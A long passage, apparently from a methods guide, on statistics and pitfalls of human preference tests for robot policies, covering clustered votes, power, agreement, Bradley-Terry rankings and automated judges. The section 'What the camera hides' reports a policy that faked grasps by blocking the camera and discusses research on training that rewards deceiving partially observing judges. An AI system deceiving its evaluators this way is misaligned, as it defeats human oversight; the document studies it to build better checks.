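The constant b is the overall preference. The other three terms are adjustments for the particular judge, pair and training run, and the model estimates how much each kind of adjustment varies. If b = 0.85, a typical judge chooses the new policy 70% of the time on a typical pair. A judge with an adjustment of +1 chooses it 86% of the time, and one with an adjustment of −1 chooses it 46% of the time. The more the judges vary, the wider the model's interval for b.

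The average of 86% and 46% is 66%, which is lower than the typical judge's 70%, so the team should say whether it reports the win rate of a typical judge or the average over all judges. It should include a run term only if it has several runs, because one run can't show how much runs vary.

A bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. The team draws ten judges at random from its ten, allowing repeats, and draws ten pairs from its ten in the same way. It calculates the win rate from the answers these judges gave about these pairs, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these win rates. The team has to draw whole judges and whole pairs, because drawing single answers would treat the answers as independent again.

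The bootstrap is a poor choice for very small or very lopsided tests. If all 100 judgements favour the new policy, every draw gives 100% and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated results from language-model tests with 3 to 100 answers. Bootstrap and textbook intervals both contained the true value less often than they should have. With 100 answers, the textbook interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well as long as the answers were independent.

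For clustered answers, Bowyer and colleagues also tried clustered standard errors, the correction worked out above from the ten judges' counts. These still gave unreliable intervals in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with clusters achieved the right coverage at every size. In terms of a preference test, this model gives each judge a personal win rate drawn from a distribution around the overall rate θ:

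personal rate ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

The number d controls how closely judges resemble each other. The correlation between answers from one judge is ρ = 1/(1 + d), so ρ = 0.3 corresponds to d = 2.3. The interval for θ comes from weighting many combinations of θ and d, with more weight on those that fit the votes better.

This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the researchers generated the clustered data from the model it assumes. When they repeated the experiments with mismatched assumptions, its coverage generally stayed at least as good as the textbook interval's. The published version handles only one kind of cluster, so a team whose votes are clustered by both judge and clip would have to extend it, for example into a Bayesian mixed-effects model.

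### How many judgements a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it gives a significant result when a real preference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. The next table shows the power of the exact test, assuming independent judgements.

| Judgements | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Power if the true win rate is 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% | 74% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 99% |
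| 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% | over 99% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% | 98% | over 99% |
| 200 | 115 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

For 80% power, a team needs about 200 independent judgements if the true win rate is 60%, about 50 if it is 70%, and 12 if it is 90%. An approximate formula gives similar numbers for other win rates:

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

For p = 0.7, the approximation gives 47 judgements, which is slightly too few because the exact test is stricter. Halving the distance between p and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

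Ten judgements are therefore enough only for differences that almost everybody sees. A test of that size detects a true win rate of 70% only 15% of the time, so if FoG's "running" result came from ten people, it is weak evidence about whether the difference is real. Small tests also exaggerate the preferences they detect. With ten judgements, only nine or ten wins are significant, so a policy with a true win rate of 70% reaches significance only if its observed win rate is at least 90%. If researchers publish their significant results and drop the others, readers will see many such inflated win rates.

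To plan for clustering, multiply the number of judgements by the design effect. Suppose the team needs 50 independent judgements and expects ρ = 0.3 within judges:

- If each judge sees one pair, it needs 50 judges.
- With two pairs each, the design effect is 1.3, and it needs 65 judgements from 33 judges.
- With ten pairs each, the design effect is 3.7, and it needs 185 judgements from 19 judges.

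The last option requires the fewest people, but the team still needs enough different clips and training runs. A pilot with ten judges is too small to provide the expected win rate, because the interval for seven votes out of ten is too wide. It is better to decide on the smallest win rate that would matter and plan for that. If a 60% win rate would not persuade anybody to switch to the new policy, the team doesn't need 200 judgements to detect it.

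Comparing two new methods with each other usually takes more data than comparing either one with a weak baseline. *VoLo*, which ran 42 trials per system, acknowledges that distinguishing three variants of its own method would take more tasks or trials.

### Agreement between judges

Researchers often report how well judges agree, and Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure because it works with any number of judges and with missing answers. It compares the disagreement among answers about the same pair with the disagreement we would expect if the same answers fell on the pairs at random:

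alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. In each of two example tests, three judges see five pairs, and the new policy wins 12 of the 15 votes.

| Pair | Votes in test A | Votes in test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | new, new, new | new, new, old |
| 2 | new, new, new | new, old, new |
| 3 | new, new, new | old, new, new |
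| 4 | new, new, new | new, new, new |
| 5 | old, old, old | new, new, new |

Three judges form three pairings, so five pairs of clips allow 15 comparisons between judges. In test B, two of the three pairings disagree on each of the first three pairs of clips, so the observed disagreement is 6/15 = 0.40. The expected disagreement is the probability that two of the 15 votes drawn at random differ, which is 2 × 12 × 3/(15 × 14) = 0.34. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.34, or about −0.17, slightly worse than chance. In test A the judges never disagree, so alpha is 1.

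Yet test A is not the better result for the new policy. Its judges all prefer the old policy on pair 5, which suggests that something specific went wrong in the new policy's clip. In test B the new policy wins a majority on every pair, and the three dissenting votes are scattered. Alpha measures whether judges agree about which clips are exceptions, not how strongly people prefer the new policy. If all 15 votes favoured the new policy, alpha would be undefined because the expected disagreement would be zero.

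Alpha also depends on how the team labels the answers. If the team calls the clips in each pair X and Y instead of "new" and "old", and X is the new policy in pairs 1, 3 and 5, the same votes in test B give an alpha of 0.25. Anyone who publishes an alpha for a preference test should say which labels they used.

When answers are labelled "new" and "old", alpha is nearly the same number as ρ(pair) in the design effect, so it helps the team decide what to collect next. When alpha is high, another judge would mostly repeat the existing answers about these clips, so the team should add clips. When it is low, more judges still add information. A low value can mean that the question was unclear, the clips looked alike or people have different tastes. The team has to look at the individual answers to find out which.

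### Several questions at once

Each additional question makes a false positive more likely. If a team asks three unrelated questions and the policies do not differ on any of them, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With five questions it can reach 23%. Comparing several methods, reporting subgroups or testing again after every few new judges also increases the risk.

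The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Holm-Bonferroni method gives the same protection and detects more. Suppose 20 judges each answer three questions about one pair. The new policy wins 17 votes for caution (p = 0.003), 16 for naturalness (p = 0.012) and 15 for smoothness (p = 0.041). Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3 = 0.017, the next with 0.05/2 = 0.025 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. All three results pass, but smoothness would have failed under Bonferroni's rule because 0.041 is above 0.017.

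If FoG's two percentages each came from ten judgements, the "twisted" result would still be significant, narrowly, after a Bonferroni correction for two tests, since its p-value of 0.021 is below 0.05/2 = 0.025. With a third test the threshold would drop to about 0.017, and the result would no longer be significant.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way for robots to choose the questions they ask people about their preferences. Each of 25 participants tried the new method and two rivals. The researchers compared the new method with each rival on several measures, using the Holm-Bonferroni method to correct for multiple comparisons. In a task with a robot arm, they scored each method by the correlation between the reward function it had learned and the intended one. The median was 0.97 for the new method and 0.75 for one rival, but the difference was not significant after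 correction. The researchers mention a few outliers, possibly from participants who had not followed the instructions.

A team that chooses a single main question in advance does not need to correct for multiple comparisons when testing it. The team can then report its answers to the other questions as exploratory, meaning a later test would have to confirm them. This is often better than using a small sample to answer several equally important questions.

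### Three or more methods

A pooled win rate can hide a loss to the best rival. It can also rank methods wrongly if they faced different opponents. Suppose judges prefer method A to method B by 36 votes to 24, and B to method C by 54 to 6. A beat B, but the pooled win rate is 60% for A and 65% for B. B's rate is higher only because B also faced C, a weak method.

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each method a strength s, in place of the exp(R) that Christiano and colleagues gave each clip, and assumes that

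P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Tung and colleagues use the same formula for people's choices between two robot movements.

Only ratios of strengths matter, so we can set s(C) = 1. B beat C by 54 to 6, or 9 to 1, so s(B) = 9. A beat B by 36 to 24, or 1.5 to 1, so s(A) = 13.5. The ranking is now A, B, C, which is correct. The model also predicts that A would beat C in 13.5/14.5 = 93% of judgements, although nobody has compared the two directly.

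That prediction relies on the assumption that a single number can describe each method. Suppose the team tests the prediction with 60 more judgements, and A beats C by only 45 to 15. No set of strengths now reproduces all three results, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 52% |
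| A over C | 75% | 83% |
| B over C | 90% | 82% |

The fitted strengths are about 4.9 for A, 4.5 for B and 1 for C. Each fitted win rate is 8 points away from the observed one, and a chi-squared test of the fit gives p = 0.008 if the votes are independent. Perhaps the fit is poor because judges respond to different things in different comparisons, such as the smoother gait when A meets B but the height of the steps when either one meets C. The model still ranks A first, but it makes A and B look almost equal, although A won 60% of the votes in their direct comparison. In such a case, the team should publish the win rate for each pair alongside the strengths.

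Clustering affects these strengths as much as it affects a single win rate. Standard software treats every vote as independent. If judges voted more than once, the team should therefore calculate the intervals with a bootstrap over judges and clips, or add judge and clip terms to the model.

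## What a majority vote can get wrong

Suppose the four-legged robot's new walk wins 90 of 100 independent judgements on "Which robot walks more cautiously?" Chance can't plausibly explain such a majority, but most of the judges may still have mistaken a slow walk for a careful one.

### What the camera hides

The best-known example comes from training rather than testing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot hand that had to grasp an object. People compared clips of its attempts, and the policy was trained on their answers. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post doesn't report how many answers were mistaken, so we don't know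 how often this happens.

A final test can go wrong in the same way. For example, one policy might grasp the object but visibly drop it in 30% of clips, while another never touches the object and always holds its hand in front of it. If a successful grasp and a fake one look identical on video, the fake wins the 30% of comparisons in which the real grasp fails and half of the remaining 70%. It then gets 65% of the votes, which is a significant win with 100 independent judgements (p = 0.004).

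Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, explain why training on such votes encourages this behaviour. In their model, a judge who sees only part of what happened forms a belief about the rest, and compares clips by

believed return = sum over everything that may have happened of (probability the judge gives it × its true return).

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and a fake one leaves the judge 80% sure that the hand is holding the object. The fake grasp then has a believed return of 8 and a true return of 0. Training on the judge's choices maximises the believed return. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is not also the best by true return, then it leads the judge to overestimate its return more than the best policy would, or it gives up some true return to make a better impression, or both. The fake grasp does the first. A hand that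 stopped after every grasp to show the object to the camera would do the second.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to what the judge believes the returns to be. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

The policy can't adapt to the judges in a final test, because their votes no longer change it, but it may already have adapted to the camera used in training. CLIP scored the twisted humanoid from rendered images, so a posture that looked twisted only from that camera's angle would have earned the full reward. Judges who watch from the same angle would also mistake it for twisted. A second view should therefore come from a camera that wasn't used in training.

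People can misjudge what they see even when they have a complete view. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting a vote as a response to what the judge believes happened rather than to what did happen. They describe behaviour by its features, each with a value to the judge. Suppose holding the object is worth 10 points and moving smoothly is worth 2. A smooth fake grasp is then worth 2 points, but a judge who is fooled by it counts 12 and prefers it to a jerky real grasp worth 10. If we ignore the judge's mistaken belief, the vote seems to show a preference for not holding the object. Once we account for that belief, the vote shows only that the judge prefers a smooth real grasp to a jerky one.

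Their paper is theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. A preference test needs only a much simpler check. After each pair, the team can ask judges "Did the hand pick up the object?" and compare their answers with the simulator's record. If many judges are wrong, the team should change the view before interpreting any preferences.

### When the better score looks worse

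Judges may see everything relevant and still prefer the robot that does the job less well. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, asked five volunteers to compare segments in which a simulated robot arm opens a window. The volunteers were shown each segment's return as a guide for close cases. The researchers report that most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return in comparisons like the one illustrated in the paper. Their explanation is that a segment can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

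The paper reports no vote counts, so we can't tell how large the majority was or how often this happened. The observation is still interesting because the volunteers could have picked the higher number on the screen.

Whether such a majority is wrong depends on what the return leaves out. The window task's reward combines how far the handle has moved towards the open position with how close the hand is to the handle, and has no term for smoothness. If the arm will work beside people, the volunteers may have noticed a fault that the reward does not measure. If the owner only wants windows opened quickly, the volunteers' taste is irrelevant and they may have chosen the worse policy.

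The reward can also fail to match the task. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write a reward function for a two-legged walker that should move at 1 metre per second. GPT-5's function adds up separate scores for speed, upright posture and height. The benchmark's reward multiplies posture by speed, so good posture can't make up for standing still. The table gives both rewards for a robot that stands perfectly upright without moving and for one that walks at half the target speed, with its torso tilted by 37 degrees and 20 cm too low.

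| | Standing still | Walking with a stoop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's reward (maximum 2) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Benchmark's reward (maximum 1) | 0.17 | 0.47 |

A preference for the stooping walker would conflict with the first reward but match the second. A lower return alone therefore does not show that the majority was wrong. The team should first check that the reward measures what they intended, preferably by comparing it with an outcome such as distance walked.

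When two robots do the job equally well, it is not an error to prefer the better-looking one. OpenAI compared a backflip learned from human feedback with one learned from a reward function that its researchers had spent two hours writing. Both robots flipped, but the researchers found the flip from the hand-written function much less elegant. That function rewarded backward rotation, with extra for height, joint effort and backward movement, but did not measure grace.

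In other cases people give up some performance for looks, as most users did when they preferred the slower Eureka-HF runner. A separate question about success, like the one in the FB-CPR test, shows when this happens. The team can also calculate the win rate using only pairs in which both robots completed the task, so that a good-looking failure can't beat an ugly success. The team should report both robots' success rates next to this figure, since it leaves out every failure.

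### What people reward in a short clip

The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this ignores where the clip starts and where it is heading. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so its partial return is lower, but most people would probably say that its driver did better.

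Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let the value of a situation be the total reward that the best policy could still collect from there. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end).

Some invented numbers for the two cars show the difference:

| | Speeds towards the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
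|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −40 | 10 |
| Regret | 50 | 0 |

Partial return favours the first car, by 0 to −5. Regret favours the second, which lost nothing that good driving could have saved.

To test whether regret or partial return better describes people's choices, the researchers asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle earned 50 points at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and incurred a small penalty for each move. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with it generally led to better policies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) also treats regret as the better description, and examines what happens when researchers interpret such choices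 as if they were based on partial return.

A vehicle on a grid has no gait or posture, so these results don't show how people weigh elegance. But they suggest another explanation for the window task. Cao and colleagues cut 50-step segments from 500-step attempts. Suppose one segment shows an arm fidgeting beside a window that is already almost open, and earns 8 points a step, or 400 in total. Another shows an arm moving straight to the handle of a closed window, and earns 1 point a step, or 50. A volunteer may prefer the second because the arm makes a better decision, not because its movement looks better. Without the clips and the votes, we can't tell which explanation is right.

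In a preference test, a clip from the middle of a task can win because of where the robot seems to be going. Showing complete attempts from the same starting position largely removes this problem. Partial return and regret then give the same ranking if actions have predictable results. A walk has no natural end, but the team can at least start both robots in the same place and ask raters about the movement rather than the progress.

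The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues note that this is less likely when the judge has little expertise. A robot arm may take a detour because one of its joints can't turn any further, and a judge who doesn't know this may mistake the detour for clumsiness. The judge's impression is still the right measure if the claim is about how movement looks, but for a claim about efficiency, the team needs to time the robot or use better-informed judges.

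### Forces, wear and rare failures

Viewers can't see some properties of a robot, however good the view is. The policy described earlier that scratched an itch with more than 3 kilonewtons of force is a dangerous example, and ordinary walking has similar problems. A robot that walks with deeply bent knees may look careful while its knee motors constantly carry a heavy load. Doubling an electric motor's torque roughly quadruples the heat it produces. Rapid vibration can wear out gears, but a video at 30 frames per second can't faithfully show anything that vibrates more than 15 times a second.

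The data to check these things often already exist. The four-legged walker that Cao and colleagues used outputs 78 numbers at every step, 24 of them force and torque readings. Its reward depends only on how upright the torso is and how fast the walker moves forward. A high return is therefore not evidence of low forces either, but the team can read the forces from the log.

A majority vote can miss rare failures when the clips show too little of the robot's behaviour. Thirty ten-second clips contain five minutes of walking. If a robot falls once an hour on average, there is a 92% chance that the clips contain no fall. Recruiting a hundred more judges would not change this, because they would watch the same five minutes.

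Measured failures have the same problem if there are too few attempts. After 30 attempts without a fall, the 95% upper limit on the fall rate is still 9.5% per attempt. The team needs about 3,000 attempts without a fall to show, with the same confidence, that the robot falls in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. That many attempts may be practical in a simulator, but they don't test for hazards that the simulator leaves out.

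A vote on short clips can therefore support the claim that people think a robot looks safe, but not the claim that it is safe. Confusing the two could cause harm if a reassuring walk encourages people to stand within the robot's stopping distance. A team that wants to claim a robot is safe should measure peak forces, energy use, collisions and falls over many rollouts, whatever the result of the vote.

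### Intentions people read into motion

"Cautious" describes a way of moving, but also suggests that the robot is trying to avoid harm. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied how readily people make such inferences. They first interviewed nine people who were watching a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. A very simple program controlled the character. It stored an estimate of the reward to come for each possible move from each square, and updated these estimates as it went along. Observers nevertheless described the character as realising, remembering and thinking. They also inferred that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward had no term for safety.

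In a second study, 34 people watched a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed medicine across a table to a patient. The goals they attributed to the arm included placing the medicine safely for the patient, but its reward consisted only of points for reducing distance and a large bonus for delivery.

The researchers' questions encouraged some of this. The interviewers asked what was going on in the character's "brain", and the second questionnaire asked what goals and knowledge the robot had. Hilpert and colleagues recognise that the wording and the human-like figure may have affected the first study. Nobody compared two finished policies, so we don't know how many votes a policy might gain because people imagine an intention behind it.

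Reassuringly, the observers' estimates of how much the robots had learned followed the actual learning curves, including a change in which robot was ahead. People could imagine that the robots had thoughts and plans and still recognise improvement. The risk for a preference test is probably greater when the main word in its question refers to an intention, such as "careful", "helpful" or "curious".

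If the team claims only that the robot looks cautious, these inferences are part of what it wants to measure. If it claims that the robot responds to danger, it has to vary the danger. One policy might slow from 0.8 to 0.4 metres per second when it approaches an obstacle, while another always walks at 0.4. Both may look equally careful in a clip with an obstacle, but only the second is still slow in an empty corridor. The team can show judges both situations and calculate from the log how much each robot's speed changes near an obstacle.

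### Training and testing on the same word

Using the same word in training and in the questionnaire did little harm in the twisted-humanoid test, because people are unlikely to read "twisted" as a recommendation. It matters more with words such as "safe" or "natural". A team might train a robot on the description "walking safely", ask judges which robot walks more safely, and then announce a safer robot without having counted collisions. The judges would have confirmed that the robot fits the common idea of safe walking, but walking that way may not prevent accidents.

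One of the 2017 experiments shows how to avoid this circularity. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips of a four-legged "ant" and told them to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". A policy trained on these answers did significantly better than one trained on artificial answers computed from the task's true reward. The researchers think the instruction was responsible for the difference.

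They then scored the policy on the task's true reward, which the learner had never received, and so had evidence that standing upright was useful. Asking new judges which ant stood more upright would have shown only whether the policy had followed the instruction. The two criteria overlapped, because the true reward included a small bonus for staying upright, but it also rewarded other things, so an ant that only stood could not have scored well.

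For the cautious walk, the outside criterion could be the number of collisions in a crowded corridor, or the answer to "Which robot would you rather walk beside?" Most people might judge the new policy more cautious but prefer to walk beside the other robot, perhaps because they find the new policy's hesitation annoying. The team would then know that its method produces the behaviour it asks for, but that "cautious" was the wrong instruction.

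### Checks that can expose a wrong majority

A check is useful if its result could count against the new policy. One of the simplest is to give half the judges a second camera view. Suppose 50 judges see only the original view and choose the new policy 80% of the time, while another 50 see both views and choose it 55% of the time. With one judgement each, the 25-point gap is 2.8 times its standard error, so the result probably depends on something the original view doesn't show. If the claim concerns people who will only see the robot from the front, the vote should use the original view, but the team should still find out what the second view shows.

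*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make people's choices follow a particular formula, such as partial return or regret. Showing people the relevant numbers, or training them to apply the formula, brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some formulas in some settings. Wording therefore seems to matter less than the other two methods, but still enough that a team can't ignore it.

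One group of judges could answer "Which robot walks more cautiously?" and a second group "Which robot takes more care not to bump into things?" Similar win rates would show that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Asking a third group "Which robot is slower?" is just as useful if judges are suspected of mistaking slowness for caution. If the third group's answers match the first group's on nearly every pair, the first group may have been voting on speed.

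Physical measurements can test that suspicion. Before the vote, the team should write down which measurements should rise and fall with the votes if the judges are responding to the right quality. If that quality is caution, the team might choose the distance the robot keeps from obstacles. The table shows invented results for six pairs, each seen by 20 judges.

| Pair | How much slower the new policy was (m/s) | Extra distance it kept from obstacles (cm) | Votes for the new policy |
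|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −3 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 5 | 9 |

The new policy wins 78 of the 120 votes, or 65%. Across the six pairs, its votes have a correlation of 0.99 with how much slower it walked and −0.22 with the extra distance. A straight line fitted to the votes and speeds predicts 10 votes out of 20, or no preference, when both robots walk equally fast. Six pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect of distance, and slowness may be part of caution. But the team can so far claim only that people call the slower robot cautious. It should next compare the policies at the same speed.

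A measurement can serve as a check even if it is too crude to train on. The angle between hips and shoulders doesn't capture everything people mean by "twisted", and a policy trained to maximise it might produce a pose that nobody would call a twist. But FoG was never trained on that angle, so training did not reward it for exploiting the angle's flaws. If the angle had been larger for FoG in most of the pairs that it won, the votes would have been more convincing. If the angle had been unrelated to the votes, the researchers would have had to find out what the participants were looking at. Hansen and colleagues' measurements of torso height and time on the robot's feet gave the Puppeteer votes this kind of support.

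The team can also include clips for which it already knows the right answer, to test whether its question and camera view let attentive judges choose correctly. Catch questions instead identify careless judges. For the robot hand, the team could pair a real but shaky grasp with a hand placed in front of the object without touching it. If 11 of 20 judges choose the fake, they can't see the difference, and excluding those 11 would only hide the problem.

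The most informative bad clip shows the suspected distraction without the wanted quality. To test whether slowness alone looks cautious, the team could run the old policy at the new policy's speed and compare it with the old policy at normal speed. Suppose the new policy had won 90% of the votes against the old policy at normal speed. If the slowed-down old policy wins 85%, training has added little that people can see beyond a lower speed. If it wins only 55%, speed explains very little of the new policy's success.

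## Automated judges and large-scale comparisons as checks

A team that has shown ten pairs of clips to ten people can check the result by asking many more people about many more clips, or by having a program judge clips that nobody has time to watch. The program's choices are useful only if they agree with people's, so the team has to know how closely they do.

### Thousands of human comparisons

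Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, collected 8,749 human comparisons of six policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers automatically turned videos of real robots into simulated scenes, ran the policies there, and showed the recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The human comparisons cover 70 scenes and follow a strict protocol:

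- Both clips show the same task in the same scene, from identical starting conditions.
- The comparison is double-blind, so neither the judges nor the people running it know which policy is which.
- Judges first describe in writing what each robot did, then pick the better one or declare a tie.
- The first ten pairs are a quiz with obvious answers, and only people who get at least eight right can continue.
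- Each judge receives a random selection of pairs.

The quiz screens out most people who guess, since someone who picks left or right at random would pass only 5.5% of the time. Random assignment also avoids the bias that arises when judges choose which pairs to rate.

Jangir and colleagues say that asking for a written reason made the answers more accurate, but they don't say by how much. The claim is plausible because people have to watch a clip before they can describe it. Written reasons would also help the team with the cautious robot. If most of its judges wrote "this one is slower", the team would learn without another experiment that the judges were voting on speed.

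The researchers left out ties and ranked the policies with the Bradley-Terry model. π0 and X-VLA ranked above CogACT, RoboVLM, Octo and SpatialVLA.

Six policies form 15 pairings, so each pairing received about 583 votes, or roughly eight per scene. If votes on the same scene have a correlation of 0.2, the 583 votes provide about as much information as 236 independent ones, and allowing for ties and for judges who voted more than once would lower that number further. This is still far more than a ten-person test provides, but the paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they are calculated as if every comparison were independent.

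The judges chose the robot that performed better overall, which mostly means the one that got further with its task. A team could use the same protocol to ask judges which robot was more cautious, but the published ranking doesn't measure style. The ranking also comes from simulation. Jangir and colleagues compared simulation with reality for three of the policies on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded in both settings, and Octo failed in both.

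*RoboArena* (2025), a separate project with a similar name, uses real robots. People at different sites set up a scene, run the policies and evaluate what they see. This removes the doubt about simulation, but someone has to reset the objects after every attempt.

Ranking agents by human comparison is older than either project. In the MineRL BASALT competition of 2021, teams trained agents for tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as building a waterfall. The organisers described the tasks in words and provided no reward function. People watched recordings of two agents and chose the better attempt, and the organisers calculated a ranking from these choices.

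### Critics trained on human choices

A learned critic is a program trained on people's judgements to score movement. In the *Navigation Turing Test* (2021), an early related study that also comes from video games, people watched recordings of human players and trained agents and said which looked more human. The researchers then trained programs to tell the two apart. This task differs slightly from predicting people's judgements, because a program may detect machine control from tiny steering corrections that no viewer notices. A critic trained directly on people's choices is less likely to have this problem.

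*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) presents MotionCritic, a critic for computer-generated human movement. Ten annotators answered 18,260 questions. Each question showed four 2.5-second movements generated from the same description, and the annotators picked the most natural one. They could answer "all good" or "all bad" instead, but did so only 2.3% of the time. Each pick gives three comparisons, because the chosen movement was preferred to each of the other three.

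The critic turns the positions of the joints over time into a single score, C. For each comparison, training reduces

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(C(worse) − C(better)))).

The loss is 0.13 if the movement people preferred scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the pairs the critic gets wrong have the most influence on what it learns. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to scores for whole movements.

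To measure consistency, the researchers had all ten annotators answer the same 312 questions. Any two annotators agreed about 90% of the time, and all ten agreed on 82% of the questions. But these annotators had studied examples of faults such as jitter, sliding feet and distorted limbs, and had passed a test. During the main annotation, an expert checked samples of their work, and they had to redo any batch that agreed with the expert less than 90% of the time. The figures therefore show that people can learn to apply this standard consistently, but ten people without that training might agree much less.

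*HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic for robots. Four controllers made a simulated humanoid copy recorded human movements, and six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared about 12,000 pairs of the resulting clips, most five seconds long. The researchers first checked whether either robot had failed or lost its balance. If neither had, they compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of locomotion and naturalness, in that order.

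The resulting critic, HumanScore, uses 539 numbers per frame from the simulator rather than the video. These include the forces on the feet and the movement the robot should be copying. A misleading camera angle therefore can't affect its input, although it may have affected the votes that HumanScore was trained to predict.

The table shows how often three automated judges agreed with people on pairs that were not used to train the judges. The third, from *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), is a vision-language model that estimates how much progress a robot has made on its task.

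| Automated judge | Material | Agreement with people | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | Generated human movement | 85.1% | Best existing measure: 71.8% |
| MotionCritic | Movement from another generator, with a new annotator | 81.4% | Best existing measure: 69.8% |
| HumanScore | Simulated humanoids copying recordings | 90.8% | Best existing measure: 84.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' model | Pairs of robot task videos | 83.2% | Same model without their training: 55.8% |

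These percentages are not directly comparable. The first three rows leave out ties, so random guessing would score 50%, but the last row requires the model to recognise ties as well. The percentages also depend on how hard the pairs were to judge. For the humanoids, a simple measure of how far parts of the body were from their target positions matched people's preferences 84% of the time, which suggests that many pairs had an obvious winner.

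HumanScore's 90.8% also comes from the same four controllers and six people that supplied its training data. It is good evidence about new movements by those controllers, but weaker evidence about another controller with different faults. HumanScore also needs a recorded movement to compare the robot with, so it can't score the twisted humanoid, which has no such recording. MotionCritic was built for the human body and can't score a four-legged robot.

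A high score from a critic can also hide an important failure. Liu and colleagues report that on movements close to the ground, such as rolling and kneeling, the controller SONIC got a slightly higher HumanScore than Humanoid-GPT (26.5 against 24.9) but completed fewer of the movements (20.1% against 32.9%).

*Towards Motion Turing Test* (2026), which Liu and colleagues cite, takes up the older question of human-likeness for humanoid robots.

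### Vision-language models as automated judges

A team can give a general vision-language model the clips and the question without collecting training data, but Wang and colleagues' results show that such a model may be little use without further training. On pairs of robot videos, their starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, agreed with human labels 55.8% of the time. After training on labels from the larger GPT-5-mini, it reached 83.2%, about the same as GPT-5-mini itself (82.4%). Newer models may do better, so a team should measure agreement for the model it uses.

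In one of their examples, the robot was told to put an onion in a pot, but it moved an egg to the pot and left the onion on the table. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3-VL-4B and a larger version of the same model both gave this attempt a 5, and two models trained specifically to score robots gave it a 4 and a 5. A person who had read the instruction would hardly make this mistake. Wang and colleagues' model correctly gave the attempt a 1.

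Automated judges, like people, seem better at comparing than at rating. On 1,000 test cases, the rank correlation between the trained model and human annotators was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for scores. A judge's comparisons can also contradict its scores. About 32% of GPT-5-mini's direct comparisons did not match the order implied by its scores.

Wang and colleagues reduce these contradictions by treating the comparisons as correct and changing the training scores as little as possible. Suppose four clips have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, but the comparisons rank the fourth clip below the first. The method replaces the scores of those two clips with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The corrected scores are 3, 1, 5 and 3, which no longer contradict the comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that if a comparison is wrong, the method carries the error into the scores.

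A model comparing two clips may favour whichever it receives first. The team can submit every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a tie if the model changes its choice. It should also report how often this happens. If the answer changes for 40% of the pairs, the model can't reliably tell those clips apart, even if the remaining answers produce a clear winner.

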